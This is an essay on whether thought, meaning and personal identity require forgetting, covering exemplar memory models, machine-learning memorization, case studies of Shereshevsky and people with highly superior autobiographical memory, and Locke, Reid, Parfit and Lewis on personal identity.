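Psychologists have built models of concepts that store every example and still generalize. The best known is the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986. *The generalized context model* (2012) explains that, on this view, people represent the concept *bird* by storing all the sparrows, eagles and ostriches they have come across, and call a new animal a bird if it is similar enough to some of these. In rival theories, people form a summary instead, such as a rule or an ideal bird.

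The model treats each stored example as a point in a space whose dimensions are features. The similarity between a new item and a stored one is

*s* = exp(−*c* × *d*)

where *d* is the weighted distance between them, which you get by multiplying the difference on each dimension by the attention given to that dimension, and adding the results. The constant *c* determines how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The probability that someone calls the new item a dog is its total similarity to stored dogs, divided by its total similarity to everything stored.

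Suppose the memory holds a dog seen at time 0 and a cat seen at time 1, and that a dog-shaped animal now appears at time 1. There are two dimensions, shape and time. The new animal differs from the stored dog by 1 in time and from the stored cat by 1 in shape. If *c* is 4, the result depends on the weights:

| Weight on shape | Weight on time | Similarity to stored dog | Similarity to stored cat | Probability of "dog" |
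| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | exp(−0.4) = 0.670 | exp(−3.6) = 0.027 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | exp(−3.6) = 0.027 | exp(−0.4) = 0.670 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, the model does no better than chance, because the time of the sighting counts as much as the animal's shape. This is roughly Funes's complaint about 3:14 and 3:15. Shifting the weight to shape solves the problem while keeping both animals and both times in memory. The sorting in the last row is wrong for this task, but it would be right for finding which stored animal was around at the same time as this one, a question that a mind that had erased the times could not answer.

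If the model lost all information about time, shape would get all the weight, and the probability of "dog" would rise to 0.98. A model that kept the times but gave them zero weight would also reach 0.98. In this model, then, a learner with a perfect memory can match one that forgets a whole dimension by changing its weights, as long as it can find the right ones.

Funes may also find that nothing seems similar to anything else. In the model, this corresponds to a very large *c*. If *c* is 100 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the new animal's similarity to the stored dog drops to about 0.00005. The model would still classify the animal as a dog in a forced choice, because its similarity to the cat is even lower. But if the task were to judge whether the animal resembled anything in memory, the output would be "no". Fixing this problem requires a smaller *c* rather than fewer memories.

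Similarity in the model also changes with context. People judge a human and a mannequin to be very similar when they compare shape, but very different when they consider whether each is alive. Someone who could generalize only by losing differences would have to give up one comparison to make the other.

### Where the general idea comes from

A critic may reply that sorting animals isn't the same as having a general idea. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a computer model that comes closer. In MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace, a list of features with the values +1, 0 or −1, even if it is the tenth encounter with the same thing. The model stores nothing else. To remember, it compares a cue with all the traces at once, and each trace responds with a strength equal to the cube of its similarity to the cue. A trace with a similarity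 of 0.8 responds with a strength of 0.512, and one with a similarity of 0.2 with only 0.008, so close matches dominate. The model then adds up the responses. Features that most of the active traces share reinforce one another, while the peculiarities of each trace have little effect on the total.

If the cue is the name of a category, the sum resembles a typical member, even if the model has never stored one. If the cue is very specific, the sum resembles a particular episode. So the general idea and the details come from the same store, and the model keeps the details accessible. It also avoids James's problem of time, because it searches all the traces in parallel.

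Hintzman tested MINERVA 2 against experiments in which people learned to classify patterns of random dots. Each category consisted of distortions of one pattern, the prototype, which people didn't see during training. On later tests, sometimes weeks after training, their accuracy had often fallen more for the training patterns than for the prototype. Many psychologists concluded that people abstract the prototype during learning and store it separately. MINERVA 2 produces the same result without storing a prototype. The prototype resembles many stored traces, so the model can still classify it when any one of them is damaged, while classifying a training pattern depends heavily on that pattern's own trace.

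This result may help explain why forgetting seems to create general ideas. The general idea remains after the details fade, so it looks like a product of the fading. On Hintzman's account, the general idea was available from the start, and fading merely harms it less than it harms the details. In the same experiments, people also classified new patterns better after training on more examples, which is the opposite of what Funes's story would suggest.

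The model does rely on some generality from the start. Hintzman assumes that experiences consist of basic properties that people don't learn from experience, including relations such as "same as" and "greater than". There are many such properties, but far fewer than a person's experiences, so different experiences share some of them. If two experiences had no property in common, no weighting could bring them together. A defender of Borges could say that recording an experience as a list of shared properties already leaves out much of what made it unique. That may be so, but the missing part never entered memory, so it wasn't forgotten. This would show that thought requires selection when memories form, not that it requires forgetting.

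It is also uncertain whether people's concepts work like this. Much of the evidence for exemplar models comes from experiments in which participants see a few items over and over, which encourages them to memorize. But the models don't have to describe people to be a counterexample to the claim that thought requires forgetting. A computer can run them, so a physical system can form general categories without forgetting. Someone could deny that such a system *thinks*, but they would need a reason other than its failure to forget. Refuting the claim about human brains would take an actual person, and the obvious candidates are Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian with an extraordinary memory, and people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM).

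### Whether forgetting prevents overfitting

The best scientific case for forgetting, which doesn't depend on the argument from Funes, comes from the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland. In 2017 they argued that the purpose of memory is to help us make good decisions, and that forgetting serves this purpose in two ways. It weakens the influence of outdated information, which helps us adapt when the world changes. It also prevents overfitting, in which a learner fits its past experience so closely that it does badly with anything new.

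Knowable Magazine illustrates overfitting with a dog bite. If you remember every detail of being bitten in one park, you won't necessarily know to beware of a different dog in a different park. The memory researcher Maria Wimber suggests it may be better to lose some details and develop the gist. Richards and Frankland go further and call simplification an essential part of a useful memory.

They draw on an idea from machine learning called regularization. According to the University of Toronto's *Why forgetting is really important for memory*, a model must forget some details of its data to prioritize the core information. But regularization often works in another way. Consider an exemplar model that can give each stored animal a positive weight, which counts for "dog", or a negative weight, which counts against it. Suppose two stored animals are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99,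 but someone has labeled one a dog and the other a cat. To reproduce both labels exactly, the model needs weights of 100 and −100. Weights that large distort how it classifies other similar animals, which is overfitting.

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the penalty for errors. Training then produces moderate weights and a small error on one of the two animals. This keeps one odd case from overriding all the others without forgetting either animal or what anyone called it. Similarly, you can remember the park, the bench and the weather on the day the dog bit you and still be wary of other dogs, if the bench and the weather count for little.

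Flexibility doesn't require loss either. Someone who remembers a friend's old and new addresses, and knows which is which, will go to the right house. Richards and Frankland say that forgetting aids flexibility by reducing the *influence* of outdated information. This leaves open whether the information itself must be lost.

Their case is stronger as an account of brains. Storage takes resources, and a brain doesn't know in advance which details will matter, so it may have no efficient way to find and maintain the right weight for each of millions of memories. Letting most of them decay could be a good approximation of that weighting. In *Memory requires the brain to forget*, the neuroscientist Oliver Hardt adds that the brain has to record events indiscriminately, because it can't go back and store one that later turns out to be important. It then fills up with trivial records that no longer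 explain anything about the present, which is a good reason to clear them out. The article's introduction also says that if you remembered every version of every face you had seen, you couldn't recognize anyone. That isn't true in general, since MINERVA 2 keeps a separate trace of every encounter with a person and would recognize a face by comparing it with all of them.

Kevin Rigley made a similar point in a comment on Hardt's article in May 2026. He argues that in Hardt's examples, the brain changes how much a memory influences us without deleting it, so we should call the process reweighting. His logic is right, but he may understate the biology. Rigley accepts that memories lose precision, and a memory that has permanently lost its details has lost part of its content.

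### Systems that memorize and generalize

Richards and Frankland wrote at a time when machine learning researchers were revising their view of overfitting. Researchers had traditionally expected that a model flexible enough to fit every training example would also fit the errors and coincidences in the data, and so do badly on new examples. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image-recognition networks could memorize the labels of their training images perfectly, even when the labels were random. When trained on correct labels, the same networks generalized well to new images despite their capacity to memorize the whole training set.

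In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described "double descent". As a model grows, its errors on new examples first fall and then rise, as the traditional view predicts, but they can fall again once the model is large enough to fit all its training data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks learning arithmetic-like tasks first memorized the answers and got new problems right only after much more training. People call this delayed generalization "grokking".

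Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorizing can be necessary for the best performance. Many categories include rare types, so a learner may see only one example of an unusual breed of dog. If it treats that example as noise, it will misclassify the next one. He and Chiyuan Zhang then found that networks did worse on new images when trained without the examples they would otherwise have memorized, so in these cases forgetting would hurt generalization.

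Two papers from 2025 support different answers. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that harmless overfitting and double descent aren't mysterious, because a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalize if it has a soft bias toward simple solutions among those that fit its data. This bias is the counterpart of weighting in the exemplar models, and it involves no deletion. John Morris and colleagues found that language models memorize their training texts until they reach a limit, which they estimated at about 3.6 bits per adjustable parameter. As the amount of text grew beyond that limit, the models memorized less of it and began to generalize.

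The second result gives Richards and Frankland some support, because it suggests that running out of space can lead a system to learn general patterns. But it comes from one family of models trained with one method. Together with the earlier work, it indicates that limited storage is one of several routes to generalization.

These networks are also imperfect models of Funes. When researchers say a network has memorized an image, they usually mean that it labels the image correctly, and it may have lost nearly everything else about it. The exemplar models, though simpler, are better counterexamples to the claim that thought requires forgetting because they can keep everything they record.

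### Whether anything matters if everything weighs the same

The thought claim is that nothing has meaning without forgetting, but "meaning" has two senses. In one sense, "dog" has a meaning because it applies to some things and not others, and a mind that forgets nothing can have meanings of this kind. In the other sense, an event has meaning for someone if it matters to them. Funes says that his memory is like a garbage heap, and a reader may feel that the real horror of his condition is that the best day of his life lies in that heap next to seventy thousand impressions of a wall.

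The argument would be that if everything weighs the same, nothing matters more than anything else. This is true by definition, but things can still matter when they matter equally. A parent may love two children equally, and both matter a great deal. A perfect memory also wouldn't necessarily make everything weigh the same. Someone could remember a wedding and a wait at a bus stop in equal detail and still care more about the wedding.

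Funes has preferences. He dislikes the fact that "thirty-three" takes two symbols, gazes at a fragrant sprig of a plant, and hardly cares that he is paralyzed. When he wants to sleep, he turns his face toward some new houses he has never seen, so that he can imagine them as plain darkness. He finds the detail a burden because he wants rest.

Nietzsche has a stronger reason to think that valuing requires forgetting. He says that people who act love what they are doing far more than it deserves. Someone who understood the past completely would see the blindness and injustice behind every great deed and would no longer be tempted to take part in history. If caring about something depends on not seeing it clearly, a mind that kept everything in view might not care about anything.

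Some commitments probably depend on this kind of blindness. A general might not order an attack if he could recall every soldier's face from the last one. But other commitments survive full knowledge. You can know that your friend is no kinder or cleverer than thousands of other people and still care about her more. Nietzsche is also describing a danger of understanding too much, and a person with a poor memory for their own life could face it after reading enough history.

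Valuing, then, doesn't in principle require losing any memories, though it may in practice for some people. Painful memories tend to hold our attention whether or not we want them to, and someone who can't make a memory matter less may have to wait for it to fade. Forgiveness requires some memory, although Small says that we need to forget in order to forgive. To forgive someone, you have to remember what they did and let it count for less, so a person who has lost all memory of an injury has nothing left to forgive.

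## People who forget very little

Funes is fictional, but researchers have studied how real people who remember far more than others think and live. The best known is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter who never took notes. In the 1920s his editor sent him for psychological testing, and the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria then studied him for about thirty years. His case closely resembles Borges's story, but *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) finds no evidence that Borges and Luria influenced each other.

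### Shereshevsky's images

Shereshevsky had synesthesia, in which stimulating one sense also produces sensations in others. He once told the psychologist Lev Vygotsky that Vygotsky had a "crumbly, yellow voice". Numbers looked like people to him, and Art of Memory's *Solomon Shereshevsky* quotes him as seeing 87 as a fat woman and a man twirling his mustache. To memorize something, he turned it into vivid images and placed them in an imagined scene or story that he could later retrace, according to Literary Hub's *The man who remembered everything and thought it was normal*. Luria found no limit to how much Shereshevsky could learn. According to History Today's *The Death of a Mnemonist*, Luria once tested him by reading him the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, a language Shereshevsky didn't know.

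These images also caused him difficulties. Shereshevsky found the film director Sergei Eisenstein's voice so interesting that he couldn't follow what Eisenstein was saying. Luria reported that he had trouble recognizing faces, because they seemed to change with every expression, and that he memorized a table of numbers image by image without noticing its simple pattern. DT Next's *Mindbenders* adds that he couldn't generalize from the details he took in and had to make an effort to forget anything.

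Shereshevsky's trouble with faces resembles Funes's trouble with the dog, and both seem to come from attention rather than memory. Shereshevsky may have given each passing expression too much weight. He also missed what Eisenstein meant because he was absorbed in the sound of Eisenstein's voice, which could happen even to someone who forgot everything by the next morning.

It is also uncertain how much Shereshevsky retained, and in particular whether he kept things he had made no effort to memorize. Luria didn't clearly separate natural ability from mnemonic technique, according to Art of Memory, and the writer Joshua Foer says in an interview reposted by Afflictor that Luria didn't document his subject's skills in enough detail. The date they met is also disputed. Mecacci says July 1926, but Shereshevsky said April 13, 1929, according to *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*. Luria's file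 on him survives, and in 2013 Mecacci was still hoping that someone would study it.

### AJ and the tests for HSAM

In 2000 a 34-year-old Californian woman wrote to the memory researcher James McGaugh about her memory, which she called "non-stop, uncontrollable, and totally exhausting". Parker, Cahill and McGaugh described her in 2006 as AJ, and her real name, Jill Price, later became public. She was the first modern case of highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM).

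*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory as Reminiscence* (Pierce, 2025) summarizes what researchers learned about AJ, a woman who said she could recall events from every day since she was 14. The researchers gave her random dates and checked her answers against diaries she had kept but said she almost never reread. They also asked her for the dates of the last 24 Easters and what she had done on each. She took ten minutes and got one date wrong, by two days. Two years later they surprised her with the same question, and she got all 24 dates right and described largely the same events.

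AJ doesn't remember every waking moment. She recalls the same types of events as other people, and news only if it interested her at the time. Her IQ was normal, but she was below average at learning word lists and other material that she had to organize herself, and she did poorly on tests of forming concepts and reasoning abstractly. These low scores are the best evidence from HSAM for the idea that remembering too much interferes with general thought. But they come from one person, and Pierce notes that people with HSAM have about the same average IQ as other people.

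Researchers have since identified almost a hundred more such people. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) describes the two quizzes they usually use for screening. The Public Events Quiz has 30 questions, half asking when a well-known event happened and half asking what happened on a given date. People who score at least 50% go on to the 10 Dates Quiz. For each of ten random dates since they turned 15, they must give the day of the week, a public event from within a month of the date, and something they did. The pass mark is 65%.

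In a 2012 study of 11 people with HSAM, also led by LePort, participants named the right day of the week for 97% of the dates in the second quiz. People with ordinary memories got 14.6% right, about the rate expected from guessing. Those with HSAM recalled a personal event for 71% of the dates, compared with 8.5% for the others, but on average they still recalled nothing personal for almost three dates in ten. The quizzes also favor people who organize their memories by date, so someone who remembered just as much but took no interest in the calendar would probably fail.

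*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 20 studies published from 2006 to early 2023. Eight of these describe a single person, and some people may appear in several of the group studies, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. People with HSAM are mostly average at laboratory memory tasks, though the 2012 group did better than others at a few, such as matching names to faces. Many also have obsessive tendencies. In one study, their average score on a questionnaire about obsessional symptoms was 31.75, close to the 33.3 typical of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But a few show no such symptoms, including GC, an Italian man whose memory was as good at 80 as it had been at 75.

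### How their memories fade

LePort and colleagues tested directly whether people with HSAM forget. They telephoned 27 people with HSAM and 20 without, and asked them to describe each day of the past week, then the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later they called again without warning and asked about the original week. Participants had two minutes per date, and the researchers counted the details specific to that day.

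Both groups gave about the same number of details for the past week. After a month, people with HSAM gave about 18 more details per day than the others, and for dates ten years back they still gave about 14 more. Pierce puts these results as percentages of what each group had recalled for the past week:

| Time since the events | People with HSAM | People without HSAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | About 50% | About 11% |
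| One year | About 48% | Almost nothing |
| Ten years | About 45% | Almost nothing |

People with HSAM lose access to about half of the details within a month, but very little after that. LePort and colleagues infer that they take in a normal amount and then keep more of it. The evidence that they take in a normal amount is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone had more to say about the past week than the two-minute limit allowed, and this could have hidden a difference between the groups.

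After a month, people with HSAM also gave a higher proportion of minor details, such as the time of day, while the others relied more on the gist. But those with HSAM could still give the gist of a day, such as its main events, which fits Hintzman's view that general and specific memories can come from the same store.

### False memories

People with HSAM also remember things that didn't happen. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) tested 20 people with HSAM and 38 without, using several tasks known to produce false memories. In one, participants studied lists of related words and later had to pick them out from a set that included new but closely related words. In another, they looked at photographs of two crimes and then read descriptions that contained six false details. The researchers also told them, falsely, that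 there was footage of United Flight 93 crashing on September 11, 2001, and asked whether they had seen it.

| Measure | People with HSAM | People without HSAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studied words correctly recognized | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Related new words wrongly recognized | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| False details accepted, out of six | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Said they had seen the crash footage (questionnaire) | 20% | 29% |
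| Said they had seen the crash footage (interview) | 10% | 18% |

The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant, so people with HSAM recognized more real words but also accepted more false details. They scored higher on fantasy proneness and on absorption, a tendency to become deeply involved in an experience. Patihis and colleagues suggest that people with HSAM may have pictured the false descriptions more vividly.

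These results suggest that people with HSAM reconstruct the past when they recall it, as everyone else does, rather than playing back a recording. However, the word lists and crimes weren't part of their own lives. The crash footage was closer to the kind of thing they remember unusually well, since they usually remember major news events much better than others do. But with only 20 people with HSAM, a moderate difference between the groups could easily go undetected.

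### Forgetting on instruction

People with HSAM might keep so much because they are bad at getting rid of memories. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* (Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 people with HSAM and 30 without it. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw words one at a time, each for a second. Three seconds after each word disappeared, they saw an "R" if they should remember it or an "F" if they should forget it. Five minutes after the last word, they saw a mix of old and new words and had to identify all the old ones, including those they had been told to forget.

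Across both groups, people recognized 75% of the words they were supposed to remember and 64% of those they were supposed to forget. They also wrongly called 24% of the new words old. The instruction to forget lowered recognition by 10 percentage points in people with HSAM and 12 points in the others, which is not a significant difference. A Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence that the instruction affected both groups equally, with a Bayes factor of about 4.4.

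The groups' brain activity did differ. People with HSAM showed more activity in several frontal and parietal regions when a word appeared, before the instruction. After an instruction to forget, they also showed more activity in regions along the midline of the brain, specifically for words that they later failed to recognize. Santangelo and colleagues think that people with HSAM process everything more intensely at first, whether or not it is relevant, and then have to work harder to forget it.

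That explanation is plausible, but more activity doesn't always mean more effort, and people with HSAM may have approached the task differently. The experiment may also have involved little forgetting. On one theory of this kind of task, people stop rehearsing a word once they see the "F". If they had barely learned it by then, they had little to forget. Santangelo and colleagues chose single words so that both groups would start from a similar level. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that they didn't test forgetting of events from people's own lives, which is where the memory of people with HSAM is exceptional.

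Their idea about processing everything matters for selection as well as forgetting. In earlier scans of people at rest, the same group found that the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had weaker connections in people with HSAM to networks that direct attention and detect what stands out. They suggest that people with HSAM may be less able to pick out what matters. If so, these people select less than others do and still have a point of view. But they clearly do select. *A cognitive assessment of highly superior autobiographical memory* (2017) reports that people with HSAM, when asked about their earlier testing sessions, recalled their own experiences far better than experiences the experimenter had shared with them.

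### Whether the memories take over

AJ said that one memory sets off another in a chain she can't stop. In *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked why this doesn't happen to everyone with HSAM. They studied DT, a healthy 33-year-old Italian journalist who scored over 90% on both screening quizzes and whose memories don't overwhelm him. They expected him to be unusually good at suppressing thoughts and impulses that don't fit what he is doing, an ability called inhibition.

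DT and 20 men of similar age and education completed six tasks. In one, they named the ink color of a word that spelled a different color, and in another, they finished sentences with words that made no sense. DT's inhibition was about as good as the other men's. So at least one person can live with an exceptional memory without exceptional powers of suppression. But none of the tasks involved personal memories, so DT could still be unusually good at suppressing them.

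*A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Cleary, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who is more like AJ. Memories come to her unbidden much more often than to most people, two standard deviations above the average in earlier research. Cleary and colleagues propose that these intrusions strengthen her memory because each one is a kind of rehearsal. Similarly, LePort and colleagues suggest that people with obsessive tendencies may remember their past better because they keep going over it. If either proposal is right, we can't assume that when someone has both an exceptional memory and a troubled mind, the memory caused the trouble.

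TL, a 17-year-old French girl, has considerable control over her memories. Paris Brain Institute's *Mental Time Travel* (2025) describes how she keeps them in an imagined "white room", in binders arranged by theme and date. She looks through the binders when she wants to remember a vacation or a friend. She keeps the memory of her grandfather's death in a chest. She goes to adjoining rooms to calm her anger or think through problems, and a room full of soldiers appeared when her father joined the army. She keeps what she learned at school separate and calls it her "black memory", which carries no particular emotion for her.

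The chest looks like what Basu calls siloing, since TL still has the memory of her grandfather's death but keeps it apart from her other memories. She also relives events in unusual detail, sometimes through her own eyes and sometimes as an onlooker, and can imagine future events in just as much detail. But the researchers can't easily check how accurate her older memories are, and the description of the rooms is her own.

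The youngest known case is AA, a 13-year-old boy described by Pedale, Puccio and colleagues (2026) in *Highly superior autobiographical memory in early adolescence*. The adult quizzes assume decades of experience, so they made a new test for AA from his interests, school records and family photographs. They made tests in the same way for his younger sister and six other children about his age. *Scientists had never seen this extremely rare memory condition in a child* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AA scored 96.3% and the others averaged 19.6%. His performance on tests of other kinds of memory was ordinary. Questionnaires filled in by AA and his parents showed normal emotional and social adjustment, though he scored above the clinical threshold for obsessive-compulsive tendencies.

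AA's case is useful because he is still growing up. If an exceptional memory disrupts the development of a self, the disruption should appear in him and people like him, but so far he seems to be developing normally. However, an adjustment questionnaire measures things like anxiety and behavior problems, not whether a child has a sense of who he is. Nobody has yet followed such a child into adulthood.

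### What the cases say about having a self

Very little of this research is about the self. None of the 20 studies reviewed by Talbot and colleagues in 2024 set out to measure whether people with HSAM have a clear sense of who they are or feel like the same person they were ten years ago. The existing evidence comes mainly from remarks in interviews and from mental health questionnaires.

AJ provides the most evidence that a memory like hers is hard to live with. "My memory has ruled my life," she told researchers, according to Nautilus' *Why This 17-Year-Old Girl Can't Forget* (2025), and she couldn't turn it off even while talking to a friend. She also said she ran her entire life through her head every day and that it drove her crazy. Yet her memory also gave her order and comfort. She describes what she remembers as her own life, so she seems to have no doubt whose past it is. Her memories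 overwhelm her, but she hasn't lost herself in them as Nietzsche's man does.

Other people with HSAM are less unhappy about it. The 11 people in the 2012 study didn't consider their memories excessively intrusive or disruptive, and as a group they were no more depressed than others. Some individuals with HSAM have had depression or anxiety disorders, but GC and DT have not. The difference may be partly due to how researchers found them. AJ wrote to McGaugh because she wanted help, while many of the others came forward after hearing about HSAM in the media. ScienceAlert notes that the study of TL doesn't explore any difficulties her memory causes.

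The evidence about daily life is also thin. Talbot and colleagues found that nobody with HSAM was consistently employed in the studies that reported occupations, but the three people they mention were a mother, a student and a man with a disability, and DT is a later counterexample. Shereshevsky's life is closer to that of Nietzsche's man who can hardly lift a finger. His jobs included reporter, broker, stage performer and herbal therapist, and he described them all as something he did in the meantime. Luria thought he lived more in his imagination than in the real world. That may be true, but many people with ordinary memories also move from job to job while waiting for something better.

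Pierce asks most directly what HSAM can tell us about identity. He thinks the additional memories answer questions about where and when things happened but do little to explain why, and he knows of no evidence that people with HSAM use them to find more meaning in their lives. He also sees no reason to think these people are any less interested in meaning, or less able to find it. His first point rests mostly on how they answer when given a date, but someone asked what happened on a certain Wednesday in 1994 will talk about that Wednesday, whatever they think about the rest of their life.

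These cases count against the idea that the more people remember, the less of a self they have. If that were true in general, DT should be severely impaired, but he works as a journalist. James's worry about time doesn't apply to these people either, since they can go straight from a date to what happened on it.

But none of them shows what total recall would do to a person. The identity claim is that a lasting self requires *some* selection and forgetting, and people with HSAM do both. A defender could say that DT keeps his sense of himself because he presumably forgets half of each week within a month, and no research so far rules that out.

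## Whether forgetting threatens or supports being the same person

Nobody seriously doubts that DT, the Italian journalist with HSAM, is the same person who lived through both the days he remembers and the details he has forgotten. The harder question is what makes him the same person. This is a question about numerical identity, and one long-standing tradition answers it in terms of memory. If that tradition is right, forgetting should directly affect whether a person continues to exist.

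### Locke and the brave officer

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke distinguishes being the same person from being the same "man", meaning the same human being. A man lasts as long as one continuous life organizes his changing matter, just as an oak stays the same oak while it grows. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times. Locke holds that consciousness makes someone the same person, and that their identity reaches back exactly as far as that consciousness does.

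Many readers take consciousness of the past, in Locke's account, to mean episodic memory. Locke accepted that if he remembered seeing Noah's flood as he remembered seeing the Thames overflow last winter, he would be the person who saw the flood. He also accepted that if he lost all memory of part of his life and could never recover it, he would still be the same man who had lived it, but not the same person.

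Locke isn't consistent about how complete the forgetting must be. In that passage the memories are gone for good. But he also says that a mind that alternately lost and regained its memories, day and night, would be two persons, even though those memories are only temporarily out of reach.

The best-known objection comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* sets it out in detail. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be a brave officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account:

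1. The officer remembers the flogging, so he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the flag, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. So the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general can't remember the flogging, so he isn't the same person as the boy.

The last two steps contradict each other. Identity is transitive and direct memory isn't, so they can't be the same relation. But direct memory fails to be transitive here only because the general has forgotten the flogging. If he still remembered it, there would be no reason to accept step 4. If a being remembered its whole life, memory would link every later time to every earlier one, and the two relations would match.

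The theory may not need complete recall. On its simplest version, remembering any one of the boy's experiences would make the general the same person as the boy, so Reid's story works as an objection only if the general has forgotten his entire boyhood. On a stricter reading, you are the person who did something only if you can remember doing it, so every lost memory matters. Locke's remarks about punishment suggest the stricter reading, since he thinks that on Judgment Day people won't have to answer for what they don't know they did.

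Locke treats forgetting as the source of the puzzle. He says few people would doubt that they were the same thinking thing if all their past perceptions stayed present in their minds. Elsewhere in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, he repeats a report that Blaise Pascal, until his health declined, forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since reaching the age of reason. Locke suggests that some angels may do even better and keep all their past knowledge in view at once, "as in one Picture". He considers this an advantage and doesn't suggest that the angels would lose their identity.

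On a memory theory, perfect recall secures personal identity only in a life that doesn't branch. Suppose a being that remembered its whole life split in two, and both halves kept all the memories. Each would be the original by Locke's test. Because identity is transitive, they would then be one person, even though there are two of them.

Reid rejected memory theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that remembering an action lets you know you did it, but doesn't make you the person who did it. He knew who had given birth to him and nursed him, though he remembered neither event. He thought a person is an indivisible, immaterial substance. On his view, forgetting removes some of our evidence about our past but has no effect on our identity.

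### Overlapping chains and Methuselah

Memory theorists can answer Reid by linking the general to the boy indirectly. Derek Parfit's *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later action, or different expressions of a lasting character trait. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these links, in which each step must be strong enough. The general is connected to the officer and the officer to the boy, so the general is continuous with the boy even if he remembers nothing about being the boy.

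If identity depends on continuity, ordinary forgetting does not threaten it. Continuity would break only if someone lost a great deal at once, probably including their intentions and character as well as their memories.

Parfit argues that we should care about the psychological links in survival, not identity itself, and that these links can be stronger or weaker. He thinks it can't be irrational to care less about your old age if you know that few of your present hopes and loves will last until then. On this view, forgetting can take away part of what makes survival worth wanting, even if it doesn't end the person.

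The philosopher David Lewis agreed that these links are what matters, but he wanted personal identity to coincide with them, so he required connectedness as well as a chain. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) notes that the standard psychological theory doesn't require connectedness.

Lewis illustrated his view with Methuselah, the biblical figure who lived for more than 900 years. In *Personal Identity* (2003), Harold Noonan describes a Methuselah who at 900 has none of the memories, interests or character traits he had at 24, although he has changed only gradually. Lewis thought a theory should make it "literally true that he will be a different person" after about 150 years.

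Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, treats a person as a series of "person-stages", each a brief slice of a life. The stages must all be linked to one another, and the series must be maximal, meaning that no further stage is linked to all of them. Suppose that two stages are linked if they are no more than 150 years apart. Then Methuselah's stages from birth to age 150 make up one person, those from age 1 to 151 make up another, and so on up to ages 750 to 900. Even if we count only the people who begin at birth or on a birthday, there are 751 people in his body over its lifetime, and 151 of them share the stage at his 400th birthday. Lewis makes this less strange by letting us count people who share a stage as one person at that time.

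Noonan shows that Lewis must accept that two people are in Methuselah's body at some moment. Some person is there in both year 1 and year 2, and some person is there in both year 2 and year 3. If only one person were ever there at a time, these would be the same person, since both are there in year 2. Repeating the argument up to year 900 would make Methuselah one person throughout, which Lewis denies. Anyone who finds it unacceptable for two people to share a body can say instead that the overlapping chain keeps Methuselah the same person for all 900 years.

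If Methuselah forgot nothing, the case for dividing his life would weaken but not disappear. At 900 he would remember being 24 but might share none of the aims he had then. Whether memory alone is a strong enough link depends on how much it counts relative to character and intention. In both Parfit's theory and Lewis's, forgetting can weaken but never strengthen the links that hold a person together.

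### Having other people's memories

A better argument that a lasting person needs limits on memory starts from a problem with using memory to explain identity. Remembering an experience from the inside implies that the experience was yours, so the explanation seems circular.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory to avoid the circularity. *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* defines it as memory of an experience that may have been someone else's. The memory must come from the original experience in the right sort of way, so a vivid fantasy doesn't count. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the experience was one's own.

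Memory and quasi-memory differ in the mistakes they allow. Shoemaker (1970) points out that you can accurately remember a man shouting a political demand and be wrong in thinking that the man was John. But if you remember shouting it yourself, and your memory is fully accurate, you can't be wrong about who shouted. With an accurate quasi-memory of shouting, you could be. Locke came close to the same idea. He couldn't rule out that someone might seem to remember doing what another person had done, but he trusted God's goodness to prevent it.

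Suppose a hypothetical being keeps all its own memories and also quasi-remembers everyone else's experiences. It recalls the party both from Nora's point of view, looking at her friend, and from her friend's, looking at Nora. If quasi-remembering someone's experiences is enough to be that person, the being is both Nora and her friend, so Nora is her friend, which is absurd. This contradiction resembles Reid's, but it arises without any forgetting.

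Locke would have accepted some of this. He says that if Socrates and the mayor of Queinborough had the same consciousness, they would be the same person. He also imagines two consciousnesses in one body, one by day and one by night, and counts them as two persons because they are "incommunicable", meaning that neither has access to the other. For Locke, then, a barrier between memories keeps people distinct. If two beings each had everyone's memories, we could not count them as two by memory alone.

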